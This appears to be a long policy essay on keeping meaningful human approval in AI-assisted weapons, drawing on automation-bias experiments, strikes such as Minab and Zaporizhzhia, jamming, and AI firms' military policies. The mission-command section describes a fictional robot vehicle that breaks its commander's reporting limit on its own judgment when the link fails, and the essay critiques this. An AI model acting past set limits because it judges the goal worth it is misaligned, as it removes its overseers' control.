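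*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* suggests that hospitals record the doctor's first decision, the AI's result and the doctor's final decision, then count how often the doctor went from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. An operator could likewise label the munition's picture before seeing the munition's own label.

Better machines may make the operator's task harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when the machine is consistently accurate. Suppose engineers improve the classifier until only 2 targets in 100 are false, and the operator relaxes and catches 30 per cent of the false targets instead of 80. The wrongful share would be about 1.5 per cent, lower than the 2.3 per cent for the alert operator with the worse machine. But the operator would contribute very little, because the share would be 2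 per cent with nobody checking.

### What experiments have found

In the broadest experiment on military tasks, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Participants saw partly hidden pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to say whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

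People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The probability of switching after AI advice was about 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. That is plausible, but the estimate for people with the most background rests on a small group, since only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. Switching was also not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right.

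Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 per cent of cases and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. These figures appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the rates from their model are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

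Cadets also paid attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested, which the civilians barely did. But cadets rejected correct advice about as often as civilians did, in 44.4 per cent of cases compared with 45.1 per cent. Both figures probably overstate distrust, because they seem to include people who kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better results, but they cannot prove it. The gap remained after controlling for knowledge of AI and skill in the practice rounds. But the cadets had volunteered, and the two surveys were three years apart. The participants were also not tired or afraid, and no aircraft was at risk.

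*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a much more worrying result from two simulations of drone strikes, one with 135 people and one with 423. Participants saw eight pictures for about two thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave a random opinion, and they decided whether to fire a missile.

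When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent before the robot spoke to 53.8 per cent after it disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second. When the robot agreed, they became about 16 points more confident, although its agreement was not evidence that they were right.

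Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military targeting. Participants could not check the robot's answer because the symbol had disappeared, so deferring to a robot they thought more capable than themselves was not foolish. But an operator who receives only the words "air-defence radar" and a confidence score can do little more to check the identification.

People do better when the evidence stays in front of them. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Each face appeared beside advice that was wrong half the time. On average, participants agreed with correct advice in 30.3 of 40 cases and with wrong advice in 17.3 of 40. People without advice misjudge about a third of these faces, which would match the wrong advice in roughly 13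 of 40 cases, so the wrong advice misled participants in about four more. Whether they thought the advice came from an AI or a human made no significant difference, which suggests that some of what looks like automation bias is ordinary deference.

Professional skill only partly protects people from following a machine's wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The operator of a munition that works well for weeks and then encounters an unfamiliar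 kind of vehicle would be in a similar situation.

Having the machine show its reasons, for instance by highlighting the part of the picture that looks like a radar, may not protect people from its errors. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce that loss.

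The results vary so much that no single rate of automation bias applies to weapons operators. The experiments differed in when participants saw advice, which may matter for design. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw any, whereas an operator of the approval version would normally see the munition's label first.

### Four disputed decisions

In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of people wrongly rejecting a machine, and write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian. Schmitt and Thurnher claim only that the computers correctly showed it climbing. Overruling a correct identification is a different mistake from misreading an altitude, but in both accounts the machine's information was more accurate than the crew's judgment.

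Two Patriot missile accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq were closer to the opposite error. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the deaths partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They also blame an organisational habit of relying on the automated settings. It is harder to say how much blame belongs to the crews, because people and machines failed together. An instruction to trust the machine less might have saved the three airmen, but it would have made things worse on the *Vincennes*.

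The argument over Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to mark suspected fighters, is mainly about how long people spent reviewing each target. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that they spent about 20 seconds, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers reportedly knew that the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

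Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting in the Washington Post, think +972's account that analysts spent only seconds on each target was probably wrong. They believe the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty commanders had chosen to demand. If +972 is right, an analyst could have checked 100 targets in a little over half an hour, and the remedy is more time for each check. More time would not have helped much if Kahn and colleagues are right, because the commanders had already decided how many errors to accept.

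On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a post summarising a Bloomberg investigation. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite pictures, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. Erfan's headline names only AI as the cause, which goes further than those findings.

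The US campaign relied heavily on Maven and struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, so outsiders cannot tell who approved this target, how long they looked at it or whether Maven suggested it.

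Tomahawks fly to a target that people have chosen, so humans were in the loop at Minab by the usual definition. If the pictures were as old as the officials say, even a careful person with plenty of time could have approved the strike.

### Five conditions for a real decision

These cases and experiments suggest that a human decision is real only if the person has five things:

- **Information.** The operator sees the target and its surroundings, and knows how old the pictures are and what the attack is for.
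- **Time.** A trained person can catch most planted errors in the seconds available after the picture arrives.
- **Competence.** The operator can recognise the target without the machine's label and knows which objects the machine tends to confuse.
- **Authority to refuse.** A refusal stops the attack, and nobody punishes the operator for a reasonable one or sets a quota of approvals.
- **Independence.** The operator has some evidence that the machine has not selected or interpreted.

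*Beyond Automation*, an article on medical responsibility, gives almost the same list. It concludes that to supervise an AI meaningfully, a clinician needs enough knowledge, authority, time, information and independence to challenge it. The European Union's AI Act, which does not apply to military systems, also requires organisations that use high-risk AI to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

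A decision has to meet all five conditions, because one usually cannot make up for another. An analyst who spends an hour on an old satellite picture will not see a school that opened after it was taken. The army can test most of the conditions before a war by planting errors, shortening the time operators have until they start to miss them, and asking them afterwards what else was in the picture. Authority is harder to test in an exercise, because operators risk nothing by refusing a simulated strike. The treatment of the last few operators who refused a real strike is better evidence.

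| Condition | Approval version, one target at a time | Approval version, 80 targets an hour | Veto version, 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Met if the picture includes the surroundings | Same picture, but less chance to study it | Same picture, but less chance to study it |
| Time | Met, unless the radar is about to leave | 45 seconds, doubtful near civilians | About ten usable seconds, probably not met |
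| Competence | Depends on training | Depends on training, and fatigue matters more | Depends on training |
| Authority to refuse | Met if refusals bring no penalty | Weak if the commander expects a steady pace | The operator may stop the attack but must act to do so |
| Independence | Met if the operator can consult another source | Little time to consult one | Almost no time to consult one |

On this test, the approval version does better than the veto version when both show the same picture to equally busy operators. But a manufacturer could improve the veto version by giving its operator three minutes of live video and only one munition to watch. Suppose the army uses the approval version at 80 targets an hour, and its operator rejects 30 per cent of false targets, while the operator of the improved veto version stops 80 per cent. Suppose both reject 5 per cent of true targets.

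If a weapon flags 100 targets and ten of them are false, a version that needs approval from a hurried operator attacks seven of the false targets, while a version that a well-informed operator can veto attacks two. This comparison assumes the operator is always present and the radio link always works. If the operator is absent or the link fails, the approval version does nothing and the veto version attacks.

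If the check fails in a share q of cases, the approval version attacks 7(1 − q) false targets and the veto version attacks 10q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 8q. The two numbers are equal when q is one third. If the check fails in one case in ten, the veto version attacks 2.8 false targets and the approval version 6.3. If it fails in half of cases, the veto version attacks 6 and the approval version 3.5.

A well-informed veto works better than a hurried approval if the operator is watching and the link is reliable, but it loses that advantage against an enemy who is good at jamming. The veto also destroys more real radars, about 86 compared with 77 when the check fails in one case in ten. These rejection rates are invented, and an army would have to measure its own. The experiments are less useful for judging the veto than for judging approval, because Kahn and colleagues could measure only errors of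 commission. Anyone who thinks a person must decide on each killing will reject even the well-informed veto, because the attack still goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

### Is adding a human the wrong remedy?

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), which DiNapoli cites, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price criticise what they call the "slap a human in it" approach. Legislators who worry about an algorithm often add a person, in the hope of combining the strengths of both. The three scholars argue that a person working with a machine is a new system that has its own problems and needs its own rules. Holbrook and colleagues' study illustrates this, because when the robot disagreed with participants, they ended up less accurate than they had been alone.

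The criticism applies to any law that requires an operator but does not specify what the operator must see, know and be free to do. It applies much less to a rule that includes the five conditions. Crootof and her co-authors want regulators to govern the whole system of person and machine, and do not propose removing the person.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) makes a more radical argument about AI agents. These systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to plan and carry out a task in many steps. A commander might tell an agent that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and ask it to find out which. The agent would decide which sensors to consult, how to settle conflicts between them, what to remember from earlier missions and when to ask a human for help.

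It is unclear how far armed forces already use agents in this way. Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice, the arms company Anduril's battle-management software, is built on a language model. But the Pentagon promises in its January 2026 AI strategy to develop agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Davidovic assumes that human judgement matters only if it helps to explain why an attack happened. The main explanation for an attack is which data reached the decision maker and how someone interpreted them. If an agent selected and interpreted the data, the person who approves the strike adds very little. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left a video alibi out of the file.

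Commanders have always depended on facts that other people selected, but now there may be no analyst who judged the evidence and can answer questions about it.

The argument is also weaker where the operator receives new evidence. Suppose an agent has chosen the search area and reported that no civilians are nearby. If the munition then sends a picture of two ambulances, the operator has a reason to refuse, and the refusal would explain why the attack did not happen. But if the operator gets only the agent's summary, Davidovic is right that the approval is nearly worthless.

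Supporters of human approval can answer that poor oversight should be improved, and some evidence supports them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings make people less likely to adopt an AI's biases. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which methods that force people to think for themselves reduced overtrust. They suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing it only when they ask for it. Both would be easy to build into the approval version. Nobody has shown that they work as well for a tired operator during an air campaign.

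Davidovic doubts that better oversight will be enough for AI agents. They process so much data, and change their plans so often, that people could follow them only with the help of another AI, which would add its own interpretation. Davidovic thinks a ban on using such agents in targeting is unrealistic, and instead recommends testing people and machines together, setting fixed limits that no language model can reinterpret, and capping how far human judgement may be from the outcome. Where people cannot judge effectively, Davidovic would stop treating their approval as a safeguard, because relying on it distracts governments from measures that might work.

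That advice is sound for software that combines thousands of sensor feeds across a whole front, since no operator could recheck them all. But an operator can judge one attack without rechecking everything. They need the recent pictures of this radar and its surroundings, not the agent's summary of them, and ideally a source the agent did not choose. An army that cannot provide these in time should not count the operator's approval as a human decision.

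## Weapons research that keeps human approval possible

Whether an operator gets a recent picture and enough time to study it depends largely on choices that engineers make years before the attack. A munition without a transmitter cannot send a picture, whatever a treaty requires. People who want a human to approve each attack are therefore also asking for funding for weapons research on radio links, cameras and operator stations, as well as on finding targets. Armed forces have two serious objections. Some attacks leave no time for a person to decide, and in others the enemy jams the radio, so requests for approval cannot reach the operator.

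### How many seconds a missile leaves

The objection about time is strongest in missile defence. Suppose a ship's radar detects an incoming missile at a distance D. The crew must destroy it before it comes closer than a distance M, because the wreckage could otherwise still hit the ship. The missile flies at speed v, the sensors need s seconds to identify it, and an interceptor needs i seconds to launch and reach it. The time left for a human decision is:

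human time = (D − M) / v − s − i

If the detection distance is 20 kilometres and the minimum safe distance is 2 kilometres, the crew must approve the interception while the missile travels the 18 kilometres between them, less 5 seconds for the sensors and 10 for the interceptor. A missile at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 60 seconds, which leaves the crew 45 seconds. At 900 metres per second it takes 20 seconds, and the crew has 5 seconds.

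The problem is much worse when several missiles arrive at once. The table is for the case where one operator approves each interception in turn and the ship can have enough interceptors in the air at once. The first column of times is for a propeller-driven attack drone.

| Targets arriving together | Seconds for each at 50 m/s | Seconds for each at 300 m/s | Seconds for each at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
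| 1 | 345 | 45 | 5 |
| 3 | 115 | 15 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 38 | 5 | 0.6 |

More operators would help against a crowd of slow targets, but nine operators facing nine fast missiles still have only 5 seconds each. Detecting the missiles earlier would give them more time. To leave an operator 30 seconds against a missile flying at 900 metres per second, the ship would have to detect it 42.5 kilometres away. A stronger radar on the same mast cannot do that if the missile flies low. A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile at a height of 5 metres only within about 28 kilometres, because the earth's curve hides it beyond that distance. Detection at 28 kilometres leaves about 14 seconds. Earlier detection requires an aircraft or a second ship further out, which costs far more than a new radar.

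The crew could also approve defence against the whole group with one command. This would use the time well, but the crew would be approving a category of targets rather than each one, much as they do when they switch a Phalanx gun to automatic.

None of this helps anyone build the unsupervised version of the radar-hunting munition. Suppose the radar's crew needs five minutes to pack up and leave. The picture takes 4 seconds to reach the operator and the munition needs 30 seconds to reach the radar, which leaves 266 seconds for the decision. If twenty munitions find radars at the same moment, a single operator has only 13 seconds for each, but the army can raise that to more than a minute by assigning five operators.

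A broader objection concerns the pace of the whole war. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, says in AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) that AI systems could eventually outpace people, who would then slow decisions down. He expects a single network to recommend decisions at every level, from frontline units to strategic command. A side that plans in minutes will probably beat one that plans in days, but most of that gain comes from faster planning and analysis, which a rule about approving strikes doesn't restrict. The munition searches for fifty minutes before it finds the radar, so an operator who then takes 45 seconds to decide adds 1.5 per cent to the time since launch.

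### Jamming and Ukraine's drones

Much of the fighting in Ukraine involves FPV ("first-person view") drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Russia and Ukraine each make millions of drones, and jammers have crashed thousands by cutting the link to the pilot, according to The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*.

Engineers on both sides responded with terminal guidance. The pilot marks a target, the onboard computer tracks it in the camera image, and the drone keeps flying towards it after the link fails. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told The Gaze about hitting what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away, which the pilot thought would have been impossible without the software. Ukrainian units widely adopted terminal guidance for FPV drones in 2025 and for longer-range winged drones in 2026,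 according to the website Trench Art. Manufacturers can add it to existing aircraft. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes standalone software for navigation, target recognition and the last stretch of the flight that works across different drones.

In most of these attacks a person still chooses the target, so a human remains in the loop. The Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet* lists identifying a target among the tasks that such drones leave to the operator. Kateryna Stepanenko, a researcher at the institute, says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that the operator of the Russian drones sets the target and the drone pursues it.

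Jamming therefore still allows human approval in these attacks, but the approval has to come before the link fails. This is easier for an FPV pilot than for the operator of the radar-hunting munition, because the pilot can see the tank before the drone enters the worst of the jamming. The munition finds its target well behind the front, where the link may already have failed, and terminal guidance can't help until someone has seen the image of the target.

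Ukraine's long-range drones are closer to that case. They navigate by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, then switch from manual guidance to autonomous control for the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). The software then analyses live video to identify military equipment. If a planner has picked a particular launcher, this is ordinary terminal guidance. If the planner has picked an airfield and the software decides which aircraft to hit, the human has chosen only a place and a type of target.

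### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that the drone responsible had chosen its final target by itself, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. That drone belonged to a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. The drones the investigators examined had cameras and Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The investigators could read the stored terrain images and said the code showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise.

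The evidence comes from one side in the war, although Times reporters saw two of the wrecked drones and photographed the computers inside. The missing antennas are the most persuasive evidence, because without them the drones could not transmit the pictures an operator would need to approve a strike.

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Whether that is right depends on what counts as the target. The investigators think an operator programs the drone to fly to a specific site, such as a petrol station, and the drone then picks out something there, such as a propane tank. If the target was the station, a person selected it and the software chose only where to hit it, but if the target was the tank, the software selected it. Either way, nobody checked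 who was at the station just before the strike, though the officer who sent the drones there might well have approved the strike even after seeing the customers.

It was probably not the first such killing in the war. Toggweiler reports in *Ukraine* that a Ukrainian unit testing autonomous drones used them to kill Russian soldiers and destroy a truck two years before the news came out. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukraine is also testing systems in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv with self-guiding drones on 2 December 2026, and that some Russian designs can now find, select and attack targets without an operator.

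Ukraine's stated principle is still to keep a human in the loop for combat decisions. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, its deputy defence minister says a human should make the final decision when civilians or surrendering soldiers may be present. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) fears that the technology will outpace such principles on both sides, and thinks hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly be on a battlefield within a few years.

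Jamming is only one reason for this. A drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that autonomous drones would let one operator direct strikes on several targets at once, a great advantage for an army short of soldiers. Pilots could also launch from further away, which matters because Russia prioritizes killing them. A perfect radio link would protect the pilots but would not fix the shortage of soldiers. An army that wants fewer operators will be tempted to drop human approval even where the link works.

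Commanders still have a practical reason to keep a person in the loop, because the software makes mistakes. Before the July strike, a Ukrainian officer told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see. A pilot quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms* called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with moving vehicles. Russian crews have put different paint and tyres on their aircraft to confuse the software. Merlin Hipp, who founded a German company that works with Ukraine, expects the next version of its model to match the best pilots. If that happens, the case for human approval will have to rest less on people's ability to spot tanks and more on their ability to judge what is around them.

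### What engineers can do about a broken link

Engineers can keep a person involved in several ways, which differ in what the person decides. The table applies each one to the radar-hunting munition when the enemy is jamming.

| Design | What the person decides | What happens under jamming | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient link | Whether to attack this radar | The attack goes ahead if a short message gets through | Weight, money and sometimes range |
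| Return or self-disable | Whether to attack this radar | No attack | The enemy can stop an attack by jamming it |
| Approval of one radar before launch | Whether to attack this radar, judged from an older picture | The munition attacks that radar | The surroundings may have changed |
| Approval of an area, a period and a target type | Which kind of object to attack, and where | The munition attacks any radar that fits | Nobody sees the target first |
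| Way back into the loop | Whether to stop an attack | The person cannot intervene | The same link that approval needs |

**Resilient links.** A fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind the drone can't be jammed and can stretch for kilometres. But it can be cut, as Horowitz points out to Schneider, and it would be impractical on a munition that circles over 100 square kilometres for two hours. Relay drones, directional antennas and satellites reach further, but they add cost and give the enemy more equipment to attack.

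Human approval needs much less bandwidth than remote piloting. A link that carries only 10 kilobits a second can send a 20-kilobyte still picture in 16 seconds, and the operator's answer is tiny. Live video needs roughly a hundred times that bandwidth. Research into clear pictures with small file sizes that still show the target's surroundings could therefore make approval possible on links too slow for remote piloting.

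The munition can also try again to send the picture. Three independent attempts, each with a 40 per cent chance of success, would succeed at least once 78 per cent of the time, but attempts a few seconds apart are not independent because the same jammer is still on. A better plan is to fly somewhere with a working link. At 150 kilometres an hour, flying 10 kilometres away and back takes eight minutes, so this works against a radar that stays put but not one whose crew packs up in five minutes.

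A munition that gets no answer to its request for approval can fly home, land or destroy its own warhead. This option fits the approval rule best, but it lets the enemy prevent attacks easily by blocking the link. If the link works in 40 per cent of cases, an army must find 25 radars on average to hit ten, assuming every approved attack succeeds. Munitions that come home can fly again, which reduces equipment losses but not the danger to the aircraft waiting behind them.

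The Pentagon's rule for weapons that cannot finish an engagement within their set time and area is a milder form of this. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, interprets the rule as requiring these weapons to return to base or self-destruct if they get no new guidance. The rule doesn't stop an unsupervised munition from attacking a radar that nobody has seen, as long as the attack happens inside the area and within the two hours.

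A person can approve one particular radar as a target before the munition takes off, using a drone picture taken twenty minutes earlier. The munition then attacks only a radar with the same radio signature within, say, 300 metres of that spot, and returns if it finds none. It needs no communications link, and by the usual test a human is in the loop. But the person's judgement may be out of date by the time of the attack, because ambulances may have arrived since the picture was taken. The army also needs another way to find the radar first, even though it bought the munition to find radars.

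Approving only an area, a period and a type of target is a weaker safeguard, though the wording may sound similar. Deveraux quotes an example from a 2018 US working paper, in which an autonomous system may operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex. The paper compares this to firing artillery at the complex, because all of it is a military objective. That comparison is reasonable for a headquarters, but not for 100 square kilometres of countryside, where most of what is there is not a military objective.

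**An exception for defence against munitions.** The time calculation justifies letting a machine shoot down missiles, which have no crew, without approval. The danger is that the system will mistake an aircraft for a missile, and speed alone does not always distinguish them. An airliner cruises at about 250 metres per second, close to the speed of the slower missile in the calculation. But a single missile at that speed leaves 45 seconds, so an operator could approve the shot. A narrow exception would allow automatic fire only when targets are too fast or too numerous for a trained operator to approve each shot. It would not cover the radar-hunting munition, because an air-defence radar has a crew and the attacker has minutes to decide.

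The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, by the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp, assumes that states will field fully autonomous weapons and that these weapons will comply with the law. Jensen and Sharp want commanders to be able to override a weapon when it encounters something its data did not cover. They cite the Soviet officer who declined to report a false warning of a nuclear attack, although the computers rated it as highly reliable.

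Such a path could open for the munition when the sensor data match, again when it turns towards the radar, and again just before the final dive. An operator who missed the ambulances in the first picture might see them in the last. But each of these points needs a working link, so they help an operator who is short of time, not one whose link is jammed.

Jensen and Sharp would also hold people responsible for overrides that turn out badly, unless the circumstances justified them. They recognise that people already hesitate to contradict a machine, and want armies to encourage intervention. These aims conflict, because an operator who expects an inquiry after every override, but none after leaving the machine alone, will learn to leave it alone. An army could reduce this problem by investigating wrongful attacks that operators allowed as strictly as it investigates overrides.

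**Making approval hard to remove.** Engineers could build the approval step into the fuse instead of leaving it to a software setting. The operator's station would sign each approval with a secret key, and the warhead would arm only if it had a signature for that target from the last minute or two. American nuclear weapons have long had locks that need a code. The army that owns the munition could still fit a different fuse, but that would take more time and leave more traces than changing a setting. A thief without the key would have a much less useful weapon.

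### Command instead of control

Some military researchers think preserving human approval is the wrong goal. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing meaningful human control with "mission command", which armies already use between people. A commander states the purpose of an operation, its limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues would treat an autonomous machine as such a subordinate.

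Critics of continuous human control argue that an enemy will attack any communications link the system depends on, and that requiring a person to authorise each step removes the machine's speed advantage. They say a machine that understands the commander's intent can continue on its own. They also argue that accountability should not depend on control by one operator, because many people design, test and deploy the system. In their view, the commander remains responsible for what the unit does, including what its machines do.

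The paper illustrates the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7 per cent. The vehicle asks for permission, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, on the grounds that the commander wants the soldier saved and the vehicle hidden. The commander approves the detour on hearing of it.

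That seems the right result for an ambulance. Now suppose the commander tells the radar-hunting munition to request approval before attacking any radar within 200 metres of a building. It finds one 150 metres from a building, beside the ambulances, and the link is down. If it reasons as the vehicle did, it infers that the commander wants a clear route for the aircraft, attacks, and reports afterwards. The commander can approve a detour afterwards because a wrong one only delays the vehicle by a few minutes, but approving an attack afterwards does nothing to protect the people in the building.

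Hepworth and colleagues could answer that a commander would set a firm limit for an attack, which the machine may not relax. That would be safer, but the machine would then be following fixed rules, and much of what distinguishes command from control would be lost. They also concede that the comparison with human subordinates is incomplete. Mutual trust does not apply to machines, and a machine can grasp a commander's intent only in some circumstances and cannot fear a court martial. Mission command works well as a model for moving, searching and reporting, but it is a poor model for the decision to kill unless one already accepts that no person needs to be involved at the time.

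Deveraux reaches a similar position from the side of military planning. The Army War College published Deveraux's employment principles in January 2026. They are one author's proposal, and the US Army has not adopted them as policy. Deveraux complains that the Pentagon's directive uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times without telling commanders what they must do before they activate an autonomous weapon, and proposes four "pillars":

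- **Certification:** operators and planners train on the specific weapon and earn a formal qualification, after both coursework and simulated missions.
- **Authority:** a policy names the level of command that may release each weapon, from a joint task force for the most controversial down to a brigade or even a battalion.
- **Restrictions:** planners complete a checklist that covers flight paths, engagement areas, targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.
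- **Accountability:** units report and investigate unintended attacks, and share the lessons in a database like the one for aviation accidents.

Deveraux suggests that policy could, for example, forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled military vehicles that look like civilian ones. Such rules are far more concrete than "appropriate levels of human judgment". Deveraux treats missile defence separately, as a case of people and machines working together. Any army that requires human approval would benefit from the same training, checklists and investigations.

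But the four pillars replace approval of each target. Deveraux holds that the human judgement is complete before launch if a trained and certified staff has planned a lawful attack. The unsupervised munition could meet every requirement, especially since Deveraux lists air-defence systems among the targets that are easy to tell from civilian objects. Like Schmitt and Thurnher, Deveraux would also define "the loop" so broadly that it includes every weapon. That definition cannot help anyone choose between the three versions, but the checklist can if it includes the question of whether the commander could have obtained a picture of the target and had someone look at it.

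### Who pays for the research

Governments are spending heavily on autonomy, mostly without saying how much of the money is for systems that will need human approval. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included 13.4 billion dollars for autonomy. That figure covers many kinds of aircraft, ships and software, including systems that carry no weapons. A munition that needs human approval would look much the same in such a budget as one that operates unsupervised.

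China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, underwater drones and four-legged robots at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. It has supported a ban on autonomous weapons since 2018, but Hepworth and colleagues call China's criteria technologically and logically implausible. In its 2018 working paper, China described weapons that nobody can switch off once started and that learn and expand their own abilities. The unsupervised munition does not rewrite its own target profile, so China could support that ban and still build it.

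Euromaidan Press reports that Russia has said less and less about military AI since 2022, while defence ministry institutes, subsidiaries of the state arms company Rostec and the Southern Federal University work on it. Kryzhanivska dates the Russian work on autonomous guidance to 2023 and reports that some systems run on a Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's computer, or on a Chinese equivalent that costs about 100 dollars. Kryzhanivska also cites a Ukrainian analyst who thinks Russia uses daytime attacks on Kyiv to test and adjust its guidance, partly by using videos that residents post.

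At least 200 Ukrainian companies work on military AI, and the government shares battlefield data with allied countries through the Brave1 Dataroom project so that they can train their software. The same data could support research on human approval, since recordings of real attacks would show how often the link failed before the pilot chose a target and how small a picture a pilot needs to recognise one.

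### What AI companies will sell

Google was the first large AI company to set public limits on weapons work. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against its work on Project Maven, which then used AI to analyse drone video for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse. In its AI Principles of June 2018, it ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. On 4 February 2025 Google removed that list of forbidden uses. In the new version it promises "appropriate human oversight", wording about as vague as that of the Pentagon's directive.

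OpenAI also relaxed its policy in January 2024, when it dropped a general ban on military uses but kept one on developing weapons. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon escalated in February 2026. Defense Secretary Hegseth wanted suppliers to accept all lawful uses, but Anthropic would not drop two limits that barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order. Neither ruling settled how far the government may punish a supplier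 for such limits.

Anthropic's objection was narrower than that of the scientists who signed the 2018 pledge. Horowitz tells Schneider that the company thinks autonomous weapons can make sense but that large language models are not ready to run them. Horowitz agrees about the models and doubts that any would pass the Pentagon's own review. As far as he knows, the Pentagon was not asking for such a weapon, so the dispute was over a request it might make in the future. He also criticises the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", because nobody knows exactly what it covers. For example, a company and a ministry could agree to the same wording but disagree about whether it allows the veto version of the munition, which has a 15-second stop button.

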